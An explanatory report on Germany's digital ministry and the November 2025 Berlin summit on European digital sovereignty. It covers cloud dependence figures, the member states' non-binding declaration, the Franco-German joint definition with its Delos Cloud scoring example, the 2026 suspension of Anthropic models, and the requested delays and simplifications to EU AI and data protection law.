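# Germany's Digital Ministry and the Berlin Summit on European Digital Sovereignty, November 2025

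## Why the summit was held, and the ministry's part in it

The Summit on European Digital Sovereignty was a conference of governments and technology companies that Germany and France hosted in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Digital sovereignty roughly means that a state, company or person can choose, control and change the digital technology they rely on, though the exact meaning is disputed. The summit produced a non-binding declaration by the EU member states, Franco-German requests for changes to EU law, promises about public purchasing and AI, and company investments that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz put at more than €12 billion.

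The summit matters because the EU's two largest economies publicly made an expensive commitment to build and buy more technology in Europe and to rely less on suppliers elsewhere, above all in the United States. In his speech, Merz said, "Digital sovereignty has costs, but the costs of digital dependence are even higher," according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025). Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS, after its German name), which organised the summit, was six months old at the time.

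### What Europe depends on

Much of the argument concerns the cloud, meaning computing power, storage and software that customers rent over the internet instead of running on their own machines. Companies that rent these out on a very large scale, from data centres around the world, are called hyperscalers. *European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, a study for the European Parliament (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), reports that three American hyperscalers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, hold about 70% of the EU market. The combined share of EU providers had fallen to roughly 13% by 2022.

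Customers had good reasons to use the hyperscalers. As Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) explains, a start-up that once had to buy servers could now pay for computing as it used it. But the hyperscalers bundle the layers of the cloud tightly, and long contracts and proprietary formats make it costly to leave.

The concern about extraterritorial access is that a foreign supplier's home government can obtain the data the supplier holds, which makes reliance on that supplier more than a commercial problem. Suppose a German city keeps its residents' files with an American provider, in a data centre in Frankfurt. If an American prosecutor serves the provider with a warrant under US law, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires it to hand over data it controls, wherever the server is. The prosecutor does not need to go through the city or a German court.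 Storing data in Europe therefore offers little protection, because access depends on which state has jurisdiction over the company. Hyperscalers now sell "sovereign cloud" products to address this concern, but Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues judge that these reduce the risk only in part, because ownership and legal control stay outside the EU.

In the weeks around the summit, three figures were the main evidence of how large the dependence is. They measure different things, and none measures sovereignty directly.

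*Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Rohleder, 2025), by the managing director of Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, put data-centre capacity in 2024 at 48 gigawatts in the United States, 38 in China and 16 in Europe. The forecast for 2030 is 95, 64 and 28, so the American lead over Europe would grow from 32 gigawatts to 67. The figures are grouped by location, not ownership, so a data centre that Google runs in Germany adds to the European total but does nothing to prevent extraterritorial access to data.

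The second figure comes from a telephone survey of 605 German companies with at least 20 employees. In Bitkom's *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025), published five days before the summit, 89% of the companies that import digital goods or services said they depended on them. Some 51% felt strongly dependent on the United States, up from 41% in January, and the same share felt strongly dependent on China. Companies estimated that they could survive for 12 months without American technology. The survey defines digital imports broadly, though. The most common were devices such as smartphones and laptops (93% of companies), ahead of chips and other components (74%) and software (72%). Asked about risks from the United States, 49% feared losing access to software and platforms, and 41% feared a forced flow of company data to American authorities. Only 14% saw restrictions on cloud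 services as a danger, which is odd because much of the summit was about the cloud.

The third is €264 billion a year, which Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues describe as the money flowing from the EU to foreign cloud and software vendors. The original estimate, by the economics consultancy Asterès, is narrower. Fermigier (2025), in *€264 Billion Annually*, describes it as what European businesses pay for American cloud and software services. The sum is around 1.5% of the EU's GDP. It is gross spending, for which the buyers got something in return, so it shows the size of the market that European suppliers could compete for, not a loss of that amount.

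Germany's federal government alone pays Microsoft almost half a billion euros a year in licence fees, according to The Economist's *How Europe is fighting for digital sovereignty* (2026).

### The ministry

Merz created BMDS, the first German ministry of its kind, on 6 May 2025, his first day in office. Digital policy had previously shared a ministry with transport, and much of the rest was spread across the government. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) called the new ministry long overdue, citing a backlog of reforms and the lack of one authority that could steer digital projects across departments. Its head is Karsten Wildberger, a former business manager who belongs to Merz's party, the CDU.

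The legal basis is the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), an order of the Chancellor, which took responsibilities from six places:

| Taken from | Main responsibilities that moved to BMDS |
|---|---|
| Chancellery | Basic questions of digital policy |
| Interior | Federal IT and networks, digital public services, general IT purchasing, cybersecurity of the federal administration |
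| Transport | Digital and data policy, digital infrastructure |
| Economy | Digital economy, law on the use of data, digital sovereignty, the government's Digitalgipfel (digital summit) |
| Finance | The federal IT centre (with exceptions), the sovereign cloud |
| Justice | Lead role in implementing the EU's AI Act in Germany |

The two EU laws that matter most here are the AI Act and the Data Act. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The Data Act governs who may use the data that connected products generate, and makes it easier to switch cloud providers. BMDS carries out both laws in Germany, and its *Digital Policy* promises to do so in a "business-friendly" way, using whatever leeway EU law allows. At the summit, Wildberger was asking Brussels to loosen rules that his own ministry has to apply.

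The direct federal administration also needs BMDS's approval for all major IT spending, which gives the ministry something close to a veto. The exceptions are large and cover the defence ministry's whole area, police and security work under the Interior Ministry, the foreign intelligence service and the tax administration. The rule does not apply to Germany's states and municipalities.

Other ministries also hold responsibilities that a minister for digital sovereignty might want. The same order gave the research ministry responsibility for "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres) and for SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. The national cybersecurity office, the BSI, stayed under the Interior Ministry, according to GUTcert's *Neues Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Staatsmodernisierung (BMDS)*, although the organisation chart from BMDS (2026) lists the BSI's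 president as chief information security officer for the federal government. The same chart divides digital sovereignty between two units, one for the state's own IT and one for the digital economy. BMDS can thus shape what the federal government buys and what Germany argues for in Brussels, but it has much less say over research money for AI.

### From Toulon to Berlin

Merz and France's President, Emmanuel Macron, announced the summit on 29 August 2025 in Toulon, at the 25th Franco-German Council of Ministers, a regular joint meeting of the two governments. Earlier that week, US President Donald Trump had threatened countries that regulate or tax digital services with tariffs and limits on exports of American chips and technology. "We are not going to accept threats," Merz replied, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. Macron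 said that such sanctions would amount to coercion and require a European response.

The threat sharpened the occasion, but the plan did not start with it. Eight working groups had drawn up the economic agenda that the two governments adopted that day, the German Federal Government's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025). It has 27 flagship projects, four of them on digital sovereignty:

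- the summit itself, which was also meant to mobilise private investment;
- cooperation on the cloud, including talks about extraterritorial laws during the revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act;
- wider use of office software for public administrations that the two states develop themselves, openDesk in Germany and La Suite numérique in France;
- a joint position on competition in digital markets and a joint proposal to simplify EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data.

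A longer chapter added a common definition of digital sovereignty, a method for assessing the dependence of administrations and companies, and a regular exchange on public IT between BMDS and DINUM, the French government's digital directorate. Much of what the two governments presented in November had therefore been on their agenda since August.

Officials then took over the preparation. In France the Direction générale des Entreprises, the economics ministry's directorate for business, led the work with several ministries, and BMDS had the equivalent role in Germany, according to *Europe does not want to be the technological “vassal* (2025) by Numeum, the French digital industry association. The officials worked on industrial strategy, public purchasing, finance and data protection. The summit was also BMDS's first Digitalgipfel, as BITMi's *Europäischen IT-Mittelstand für Digitale Souveränität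 nutzen* points out. The day before, the ministry held a side event, a forum on public procurement that the August agenda had called for. BMDS's *Side-Events* (2025) describes the forum as a place to agree on common challenges in IT purchasing.

In a July 2026 declaration, the two governments welcomed "significant progress" on the agenda (German Federal Government, 2026). They were judging their own work, and the record on digital sovereignty is more mixed. The agenda had promised to revive the Forum for the Future, a Franco-German networking body, but the digital ministers relaunched it only on 17 June 2026, ten months after Toulon. One of its first tasks was to develop a method for measuring what digital dependence costs businesses (BMDS, *Franco-German Forum for the Future*, 2026), so part of the work of measuring the problem was only beginning.

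### The day and the guest list

The summit took place in a converted gasometer on the EUREF campus in Berlin. Wildberger opened it with Roland Lescure, the French minister for the economy and digital sovereignty, and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology. According to heise online's *European Digital Summit*, Wildberger argued that having a real choice is the core of digital sovereignty and that Europe had been a customer and spectator for too long.

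Seven panels followed, and BMDS's *Programme* (2025) lists their speakers. The panels covered the digital omnibus (the Commission's package to simplify EU digital law, due the next day), start-up funding, the cloud, AI, the planned European digital identity wallet, digital commons (software and other resources that are free to share and reuse) and fair competition. The cloud panel consisted of the heads of four European providers (Scaleway, Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits and OVHcloud) and the economist Cristina Caffarra of the EuroStack initiative. The chief executives of SAP, Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Orange sat on the AI panel. Outside, six glass pavilions showed European products, including quantum computers, robots, open-source software and the payment system Wero.

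Merz and Macron spoke last. Macron could point to an outage that same day at Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, which had disrupted services. The two leaders differed in tone. heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* reports that Merz called for sovereignty "where achievable" and did not want to exclude any supplier that follows the rules, whereas Macron wanted buyers to choose the European product wherever one exists. Neither government presented the summit as a move against Washington, and a French presidency official told reporters that it was not about "confrontation" with the United States or China.

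BMDS expected over 1,000 guests, including digital ministers from 23 member states, according to its *Summit for More Digital Sovereignty Starts in Berlin* (2025). After the summit, France and Germany told the other governments in a note, the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), that it had drawn more than 900 participants and delegations from "nearly all" member states. The smaller countries attending included Luxembourg, which sent Elisabeth Margue, its minister for media and connectivity, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg calls for greater simplification at European Digital Sovereignty Summit* (2025).

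Aline Blankertz, an economist at the anti-monopoly group Rebalance Now, objected in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* (2025) that the organisers had mostly sidelined civil society. Civil society groups got two short contributions at the end of the panel on digital commons, and the organisers had uninvited one representative from that panel a week earlier. She saw no room for disagreement at any point in the day.

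Second, Blankertz thinks it naïve to conclude that the American companies had no influence because they were absent from the stage. Bitkom, whose members include large American technology firms, hosted the biggest side event, an evening with Numeum that drew over 700 people. According to the programme, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, also sat on the panel about the identity wallet, which strengthens her case a little. But the firms' membership of Bitkom doesn't prove that they had influence. Blankertz offers only rumours that they are pressing against a shift away from their services, and Bitkom had said publicly before the summit that Germany must free itself from one-sided dependencies.

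According to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025), the summit was meant to publicise and promote European companies that can serve the home market. Given that aim, leaving Amazon, Microsoft and Google off the stage makes sense. Blankertz doubts the aim itself because Google alone has bought or invested in more than 6,000 companies, so money that European buyers spend on a start-up may still go to Big Tech. She does not name an exhibitor in Berlin to which this applies.

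The complaint about civil society is harder to answer, because the summit also dealt with legislation. BMDS's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) lists civil society among the participants. But no privacy or consumer group sat on the panel about the digital omnibus, a package that would change data protection law and that privacy advocates were already criticising. The panel members were Wildberger, his French colleague Anne Le Hénanff, Virkkunen and the president of an association of small technology companies.

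## The declaration and the attempt to define digital sovereignty

France and Germany hosted the summit, but the declaration that EU governments signed there began in Austria. Austria called digital sovereignty a top priority in a note for a meeting of telecoms ministers on 6 June 2025, and stressed that autarky was not the aim (Council of the EU, *Need for strenghtening Europe's digital sovereignty*, 2025). Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary for digitalisation, convened a group of experts, and consultations on an Austrian charter ran through the summer. Representatives of all 27 member states came to Vienna on 12 September, according to a speech in the Austrian Parliament (2025). MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025) reports that they settled the key points there.

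Pröll announced in Berlin on 18 November that every member state had signed. A speaker in the Austrian Parliament (2026) later credited the signatures to "all 27 digital ministers", which is slightly inaccurate because a state secretary signed for Croatia, according to the Croatian Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation's *State Secretary Šimundža Nikolić signs the Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). Nobody disputes that all 27 governments signed.

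They risked little by doing so, because the declaration has no legal force. Pröll called it the start of a shared commitment, "not the end of the process".

### What the governments signed

The EU member states' *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* defines digital sovereignty more than once. The opening describes it as the ability of the EU and its members to act autonomously and choose their own solutions. The next paragraph gives a "common understanding" that covers both the ability of states to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies, and the ability of people, businesses and institutions to act independently "without undue reliance on external actors".

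A country can regulate a technology and still depend on its supplier. Germany can regulate Microsoft under German and EU law, but its ministries would struggle to work for a week without Microsoft's software. Germany is therefore already fairly sovereign by the first part of the common understanding, but not by the second, unless its reliance on Microsoft is judged not to be "undue". The signatories give no test for deciding that.

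The signatories are clearer about what they reject. They state twice that digital sovereignty is not protectionism, and they call self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable". They want the ability to act "where it matters most". Their one example is Europe's most sensitive data, which they say should have effective protection from outside interference and from non-European laws. This is the problem of extraterritorial access, though they do not say which data count as most sensitive. Alongside this goal, they list practical instruments including the European digital identity wallet, a system for exchanging official documents between countries, and shared data spaces. These may be useful, but none of them would stop an American court from ordering an American company to hand over data.

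The declaration's wording on public purchasing is permissive. Measures to raise investment "can also include targeted use of public procurement" to support demand for EU suppliers and their market share. Open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change, "can play an important role" if it meets high cybersecurity standards and if reliable proprietary products complement it where appropriate. The signatories set no such cybersecurity condition for proprietary software, which is odd because buyers cannot inspect most of it.

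The governments also prefer existing structures to new ones. They say governance should be transparent and involve civil society and academia, but they create no body to provide it and make no one responsible for the follow-up.

The declaration has no targets, deadlines or money, and it names no country or company. Where the signatories mention common European assets in AI, data and cloud, they add that they do not want to prejudge the negotiations on the EU's long-term budget. The text contains no commitment that could be checked, such as "by 2030, half of public cloud spending goes to EU providers", so it would be hard to accuse a government of breaking it even if that government never moved a contract to a European supplier. Austria's own note to the other governments nine days later, the Council of the EU's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), was blunter and begins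 with Europe's dependence on "a few large international providers".

Two early favourable responses show how much room this leaves for interpretation. *European Summit on Digital Sovereignty* (2025), a statement by the German internet industry association eco, praises the stance against protectionism. eco's chair, Oliver Süme, wants rules that let companies reach different conclusions depending on their business, rather than uniform requirements. eco has its own four criteria for companies: legal clarity, control over data, freedom to choose and develop technology, and transparent supply chains.

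Michael Nentwich, who directs the Institute for Technology Assessment in Vienna, hopes for something more ambitious. In the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Austrian initiative* (2025), he says it is "high time" for Europe to reduce its strategic dependencies, and names a European cloud service and social platforms in line with European values as the next steps. The declaration includes neither. Nentwich sat in Pröll's expert group, so he is not a neutral observer. Blankertz thought the declaration catered both to those who want to promote Europe's economy and to those who want to avoid a confrontation with the United States, and these two reactions fit her reading well.

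A stricter text would probably not have received 27 signatures. The harder task of defining what counts as sovereign went to a smaller group.

### The joint paper

France and Germany announced a task force on digital sovereignty at the summit. Its members came from BMDS, the German Chancellery and the Direction générale des Entreprises, the French directorate that had helped to prepare the summit. On 17 June 2026, the two governments published the resulting definition at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. It is addressed mainly to the European Commission and the other member states. In BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026), Wildberger says he wants as many member states as possible to support the definition, and wants to write it into future EU legislation.

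The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines digital sovereignty as the ability to "develop, provide, use, adapt and control" digital technology, including hardware, independently and securely. This ability is meant to let the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation act independently and make the final decisions about its own processes.

The joint paper's definition is tighter than the declaration's. It adds developing and controlling technology, and the phrase "final decision-making authority" at least lets one ask, in a concrete case, who can switch a system off. But it covers only organisations and public bodies, whereas the declaration also covered individuals. Citizens appear later in the paper, as people who need basic digital skills.

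The two governments then break the definition into six dimensions, some with much firmer criteria than others.

| Dimension | Most concrete criteria |
|---|---|
| Implementing and enforcing one's own conditions | The provider's top holding company has its seat in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner state; the provider discloses ownership shares, including those of subcontractors, and its dependence on third countries; legal and technical limits on extraterritorial access |
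| Designing, deploying and using technology | A strong research base; enough skilled people to buy, develop and run systems; users can help to develop them, especially through open source |
| Creating economic value | Share of value added in the EU; location of research, core development, critical support and skilled staff |
| Protecting data | No detailed list: the Commission should set the highest standards for the most sensitive data and make privacy-enhancing technologies mandatory |
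| Replacing and connecting systems | Users can change provider within reasonable time and cost; open interfaces; a full list of software components; exit plans and several vendors |
| Resilient infrastructure | Critical IT under domestic control and, in future, mainly from EU suppliers; enough sovereign data centres, energy and networks |

The strictest criterion is the seat of the top holding company, which Amazon could not meet by founding a subsidiary in Germany. But the exception for "trusted international partners" may be wide. Such partners respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, meet basic data protection standards, and fulfil Europe's own sovereignty requirements. The two governments do not say whether the United States is one of them. Le Monde Informatique's *Le couple franco-allemand s'accorde sur la souveraineté numérique* calls the language on partners an important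 concession to the German approach, and notes that Germany had recently agreed with Amazon's cloud division on a €7.8 billion cloud isolated from the rest of its infrastructure.

The main objection to such a criterion, made in a commentary from the Swiss business school IMD, is that Europe should regulate technology risks through evidence-based assessment rather than exclude suppliers by nationality. This is a fair objection to using a supplier's seat as the only test, but the joint paper treats it as one criterion among many. The seat is also evidence of the risk of extraterritorial access, as the CLOUD Act shows.

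The weakest part of the paper is how it combines the criteria. The first rule is that requirements rise with risk. A city could put the opening hours of its swimming pools on almost any server, but its residents' tax records would need much more protection. The second rule is that strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, depending on the context. France and Germany mention "different weightings" but give no weights, and they set no minimum for any dimension.

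The paper also has considerable limits. It is not binding, does not require states to invest or spend, and sets no conditions on what private companies buy. When authorities use its criteria in public spending, the principles of proportionality and cost efficiency still apply, so they may well choose a cheaper American product. Trade agreements take precedence too. The paper leaves out defence and national security, which belong to the member states under the EU treaties, although its second dimension still calls for sufficient skills in key technologies for the defence industry.

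### An illustration: Delos Cloud

Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, shows what the missing weights mean in practice. It offers Microsoft services to the German public sector from its own data centres. *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"* (Kerkmann and Bomke, 2025) describes it as under SAP's control and free from access by US authorities. According to Delos Cloud (2024), the company owns the infrastructure and runs the platform, while Microsoft supplies the technology. Public bodies have been able to use it since early 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch critical infrastructure lags Europe's cloud sovereignty divide, SAP executive warns*.

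Delos does well on data. Customer data stay in Germany, the system is physically separate from Microsoft's own cloud, and the cybersecurity office BSI monitors and controls the technical data that leave it. european.cloud's *Delos Cloud* adds that Delos can keep running without software updates in a crisis. That helps for a while, but a cloud without security updates becomes easier to attack every month.

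Delos also signed two agreements on the day of the summit. One is with Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini that offers Microsoft technology in France on a similar model, and the two companies promised to help each other in a crisis. The other is with Microsoft and is meant to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). Delos would then have a legal right to use the necessary Microsoft code, as TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reports. The Microsoft agreement is a memorandum of understanding and has not been tested in a real emergency.

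But Delos still uses Microsoft's technology, so an authority that moves to it keeps its files, habits and staff training tied to Microsoft's products. The German Informatics Society made this objection while Olaf Scholz was still Chancellor. According to RPTU's *Microsoft cloud data trap?*, the society warned that the spread of Microsoft's products in public administration, partly encouraged by Scholz's support for Delos, was deepening an already alarming dependence.

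The table below scores Delos on the six dimensions, from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong). The scores are illustrative and come from neither government.

| Dimension | Delos Cloud | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing and enforcing | German parent company, German operator | 2 |
| Designing and using technology | Microsoft designs the core technology | 0 |
| Economic value | Operation in Germany, core development at Microsoft | 1 |
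| Protecting data | Data in Germany, separate from Microsoft, BSI oversight | 2 |
| Replacing systems | Users stay tied to Microsoft's products | 0 |
| Resilient infrastructure | Own data centres and crisis agreements, but an American product | 1 |

With equal weights, Delos gets 6 points out of 12, or 50%. An authority that mainly fears foreign governments will read its files might triple the weight of enforcement and data protection, which would raise Delos to 14 out of 20, or 70%. If another authority mainly wants to be able to leave Microsoft and triples the weight of design and replaceability instead, the same product gets 6 out of 20, or 30%. Both authorities would be following the joint paper. If the two governments had set a minimum of 1 in every dimension, Delos would fail whatever the weights.

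This flexibility is defensible, since the two authorities face different risks. Martin Merz, who heads SAP's sovereign cloud business, told Computer Weekly that a cloud is either sovereign or not: "You can't have it halfway." But in the same interview, his answer depended on who sets the standard. He said Amazon's cloud would count as sovereign for SAP if the relevant cybersecurity agency approved it, and that some customers accept nothing outside their own data centre.

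France and Germany will soon have to decide for themselves whether a product counts as sovereign. According to BMDS, one of the first tasks of their relaunched Forum for the Future is to compile a joint catalogue of sovereign digital solutions. The joint paper does not settle whether Delos belongs in it.

### Capacity or control

On 12 June 2026, five days before the joint paper came out, a US government directive citing national security led the American AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was an unusually clear example of Europe's dependence on the United States. Davies (2026), in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, reports for Euronews that the ban covered foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and links it directly to the ministers' appeal. Davies quotes Wildberger as saying, "Rules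 can change overnight, and sovereignty means we can still act if things like ..."

The suspension did not prompt the paper, which had taken months to write. The suspension was also short. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates the models' return to 1 July. But the suspension is a good test of what the two governments had written, and of a criticism made of the summit on its first day.

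Anke Hassel and Frieder Kitsch argued that the summit treated sovereignty as a matter of capacity, or how much infrastructure Europe can build, when the issue is control. The Jacques Delors Centre's *European Tech Sovereignty Requires Digital Leverage, Not Self-Sufficiency* (2025) summarises their argument that Europe needs strategic capabilities and the power to govern digital markets, and should not rely solely on industrial policy or infrastructure subsidies.

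This seems right as a description of the summit's headline figure, €12 billion of investment, but it fits the declaration less well. In the declaration, the governments defined sovereignty partly as the power to regulate, and promised to use their supervisory tools against entrenched market positions in AI and cloud. However, they failed to back this up with anything concrete.

The June suspension supports Hassel and Kitsch on the main point, because more data centres in Europe would not have kept Anthropic's models available. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the suspension as a "kill switch", the remote shutdown of a service, and concludes that hosting data and computing power in France would not prevent American services from being shut down this way. The council thinks a large or lasting shutdown of ordinary cloud and office services is unlikely,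 but it cites the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him.

However, control is of little use without an alternative to switch to. An authority could have had open interfaces, an exit plan and a contract allowing it to leave Anthropic at once, and still have found no European model of the same quality. Mukherjee and Marchandon wrote for Reuters that week, in *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*, that alternatives remained scarce. The French council therefore wants Europe to build its own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and to give European developers a share of its public computing power. It warns that new data centres will do little for sovereignty if American companies use most of them.

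The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge disagrees with Hassel and Kitsch from the other direction. It argues that Europe "must move beyond control as its organising principle" because Europe faces possible war and faster technological competition, and that trying to exclude the American technology giants fully may be a distraction. It favours quickly financing digital technology together with clean energy and defence innovation. Speed matters, but few people in this debate propose full exclusion, and the events of June 2026 make it hard to treat control as secondary, at least for the most advanced AI.

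The joint paper partly answers Hassel and Kitsch. Its definition includes "control" and "final decision-making authority", and its criteria on company seats, extraterritorial access and exit plans all concern control. Its dimensions on economic value and infrastructure are more about capacity. Combining the two would be sensible if an authority had to rule on both.

The offsetting rule is a weakness because it lets a provider's economic contribution to the EU make up for its exposure to foreign law. An American hyperscaler that built data centres in Germany, hired thousands of engineers there and moved part of its research to Munich would earn credit for jobs, research and value added in the EU. Under the joint paper, a buyer could let that credit make up for a parent company that must obey American orders. A cautious buyer could refuse, and the rule that requirements rise with risk supports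 refusing, but nothing obliges buyers to do so. Only EU law could oblige them, for example through fixed grades of sovereignty in the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the two governments hoped to influence with their paper.

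## The changes to EU law that France and Germany asked for

France and Germany named seven areas for action at the summit. According to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*, they included simpler EU digital rules, stronger competition in strategic markets and higher protection standards for Europe's most sensitive data, all of which depend on EU law. The rest of the programme (digital commons, the identity wallet, open-source tools for administrations, frontier AI and the task force) depends more on money, purchasing and cooperation.

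Neither government can make EU law or formally propose it. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must both agree to it. France and Germany have about a third of the EU's population, which gives them considerable weight in Council votes, but they still need allies. The DMA, the EU's law on very large digital platforms, offers a quicker route because the Commission decides which companies fall under it.

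### The delay to the high-risk AI rules

France and Germany wanted the AI Act's high-risk rules to start 12 months later than planned. These rules cover AI used for sensitive purposes, such as sorting CVs, marking exams or deciding on loans, and AI built into regulated products such as toys. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software would have to manage the software's risks, document how it works, check the data behind it and make sure a person can oversee it.

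Wildberger had proposed the delay months before the summit, and in October 2025 the German government put it in a letter to Brussels, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. At the summit, France joined Germany in supporting it. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reports that Sweden and Czechia had also argued for a later start, while Spain and the Netherlands thought a delay would weaken the safeguards before they had a chance to work.

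EU legislators agreed on a delay in 2026, and it is longer than the one France and Germany had asked for.

| High-risk AI | Original start | Start after a 12-month delay | Start under the 2026 agreement | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

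A leaked Commission draft already contained the December 2027 date when the ministers spoke in Berlin, so the summit deserves little credit for the delay (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, Euronews). Germany's earlier lobbying may have influenced the draft, and French support probably helped in the Council. But the Commission had its own reason to delay, since the technical standards were late.

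That is a good reason. The AI Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be accurate enough for its purpose, and the standards are supposed to spell out what a company has to measure and document to show this. Without them, a small company has to guess, and may have to redo the work once they come out. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, similarly said in Berlin that the law came with "too many uncertainties".

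During the 16-month delay, job applicants rejected by software will not benefit from the new duties, though data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

Missing standards cannot justify everything Germany wanted, however. Its October letter ran to more than ten pages and also asked the Commission to:

- delete the duty to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights;
- extend the AI Act's exemption for research to tests in real-world conditions;
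- extend relief meant for companies with fewer than 10 employees to those with up to 249;
- look beyond computing power when deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk".

heise online objects that the relief for smaller companies would free 99% of EU companies from many of the AI Act's obligations. This seems overstated. The provision in question, Article 63, only lets very small companies meet parts of one duty, on quality management, in a simplified way. And a count of companies says little about how many people their systems affect. The request to delete the assessment of fundamental rights is more serious, because it would remove a safeguard permanently. A delay at least leaves the safeguard in the law.

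### Data protection

France and Germany also called for a simpler General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Germany's October letter was vague about the GDPR. In it, Germany asked for the broadest possible exemptions for small and medium-sized companies and for low-risk data processing, and for no consent requirement for cookies that clearly do not affect privacy. Germany was more specific about the Data Act and asked for whole parts of it to be deleted.

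The Commission's draft went further on AI. Armangau and Genovese write that it would make personal data easier to use for training AI models, reduce cookie requests and make national authorities apply the GDPR more uniformly. The last change is hard to object to, because a company operating in several member states can currently face different interpretations of the same article.

Merz welcomed the planned changes and said he wanted to put data security before data protection, according to heise online. Data security keeps outsiders away from data, while data protection limits what the holder may do with it. A health app that encrypted its users' records and then sold them to an insurer could have excellent data security but poor data protection. Merz called his priority a good offer to citizens as well as companies, but the benefit to companies is easier to see.

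The Commission proposed the data protection changes separately from the AI delay, and they have moved more slowly. In July 2026 the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) asked for "more ambition" in the negotiations on the remaining simplification packages, including the digital one, and decided to set up a high-level working group to help finish them. It added that the EU should maintain "relevant standards and policy goals", but did not specify which ones.

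### Does simplification make Europe more sovereign?

In its account of the summit, the German government explains digital sovereignty partly as "removing bureaucratic hurdles", and Merz said that unnecessary EU regulation must not hold back Europe's capacity to innovate (German Federal Government). Wildberger said that companies should build products first and then look very seriously at whether they are safe, an approach he described as learning from mistakes. Macron also supported simplification. Le Hénanff pointed to the American and Chinese lead in AI and said that Europe must not hinder its own companies.

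Business groups mostly agreed. Commenting on the Commission's technology package in June 2026, Bitkom said companies were calling for less complexity rather than more money. The *Joint Statement Franco-German Summit on Digital Sovereignty*, which the French start-up association France Digitale issued with other European tech organisations, was more careful and asked for a clear and coherent framework that "protects users without holding back innovation".

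There are two separate objections, and they need different answers.

One objection is that people lose protection. Three NGOs wrote to Virkkunen that the planned changes "go far beyond mere simplification" and would deregulate core elements of the GDPR, the AI Act and the rules on electronic privacy. This fairly describes some of the requests. Aligning two definitions of the same term or merging two reporting duties is simplification. But deleting an assessment of fundamental rights means deciding that the assessment isn't worth its cost, and it would be more honest to defend the deletion on those terms.

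The other objection is that the changes won't reduce dependence. EU rules apply to everyone who sells in the EU, so a delay for a Berlin start-up is also a delay for Microsoft. Members of the European Parliament told Euronews that the package would benefit American Big Tech, which they accused of being slow to comply with the current rules. The best reply is that compliance costs are a greater burden for small companies. If documenting a system costs €200,000, to take an invented figure, that could be a tenth of a start-up's annual budget but a negligible share of Microsoft's. Simpler rules could therefore help European challengers somewhat more than the incumbents. But this is a reason to give relief to small companies, and a general delay gives the same relief to the largest ones.

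Blankertz, who heard "first innovate, then regulate" at every opportunity in Berlin, also asks whether European companies will behave any differently from American ones if the rules are weaker and venture capital plays a larger role. They may not, in which case a European company under European law would still help a government that worries about American court orders, but would do much less for a citizen who worries about what companies do with personal data.

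The French and German ministers had slightly different priorities. Wildberger complained that regulation was too complicated, while Lescure stressed enforcing the EU's existing laws on digital platforms, including the DMA, as heise online noted. Lescure's emphasis is closer to the declaration's idea of sovereignty.

### Cloud competition and the DMA

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) was the only regulation that won praise at the summit. In their joint paper on changes to EU law, France and Germany complained of "predatory practices" by some companies in the cloud and AI markets. They wanted the DMA to apply to the cloud, and they wanted the Commission to examine AI as well.

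The Commission responded quickly to their request on cloud services. Virkkunen announced in Berlin that it had opened three market investigations. Two concerned whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers, the companies to which the DMA's special duties apply. The third concerned whether those duties suit cloud services. The Commission did not open a separate investigation into AI.

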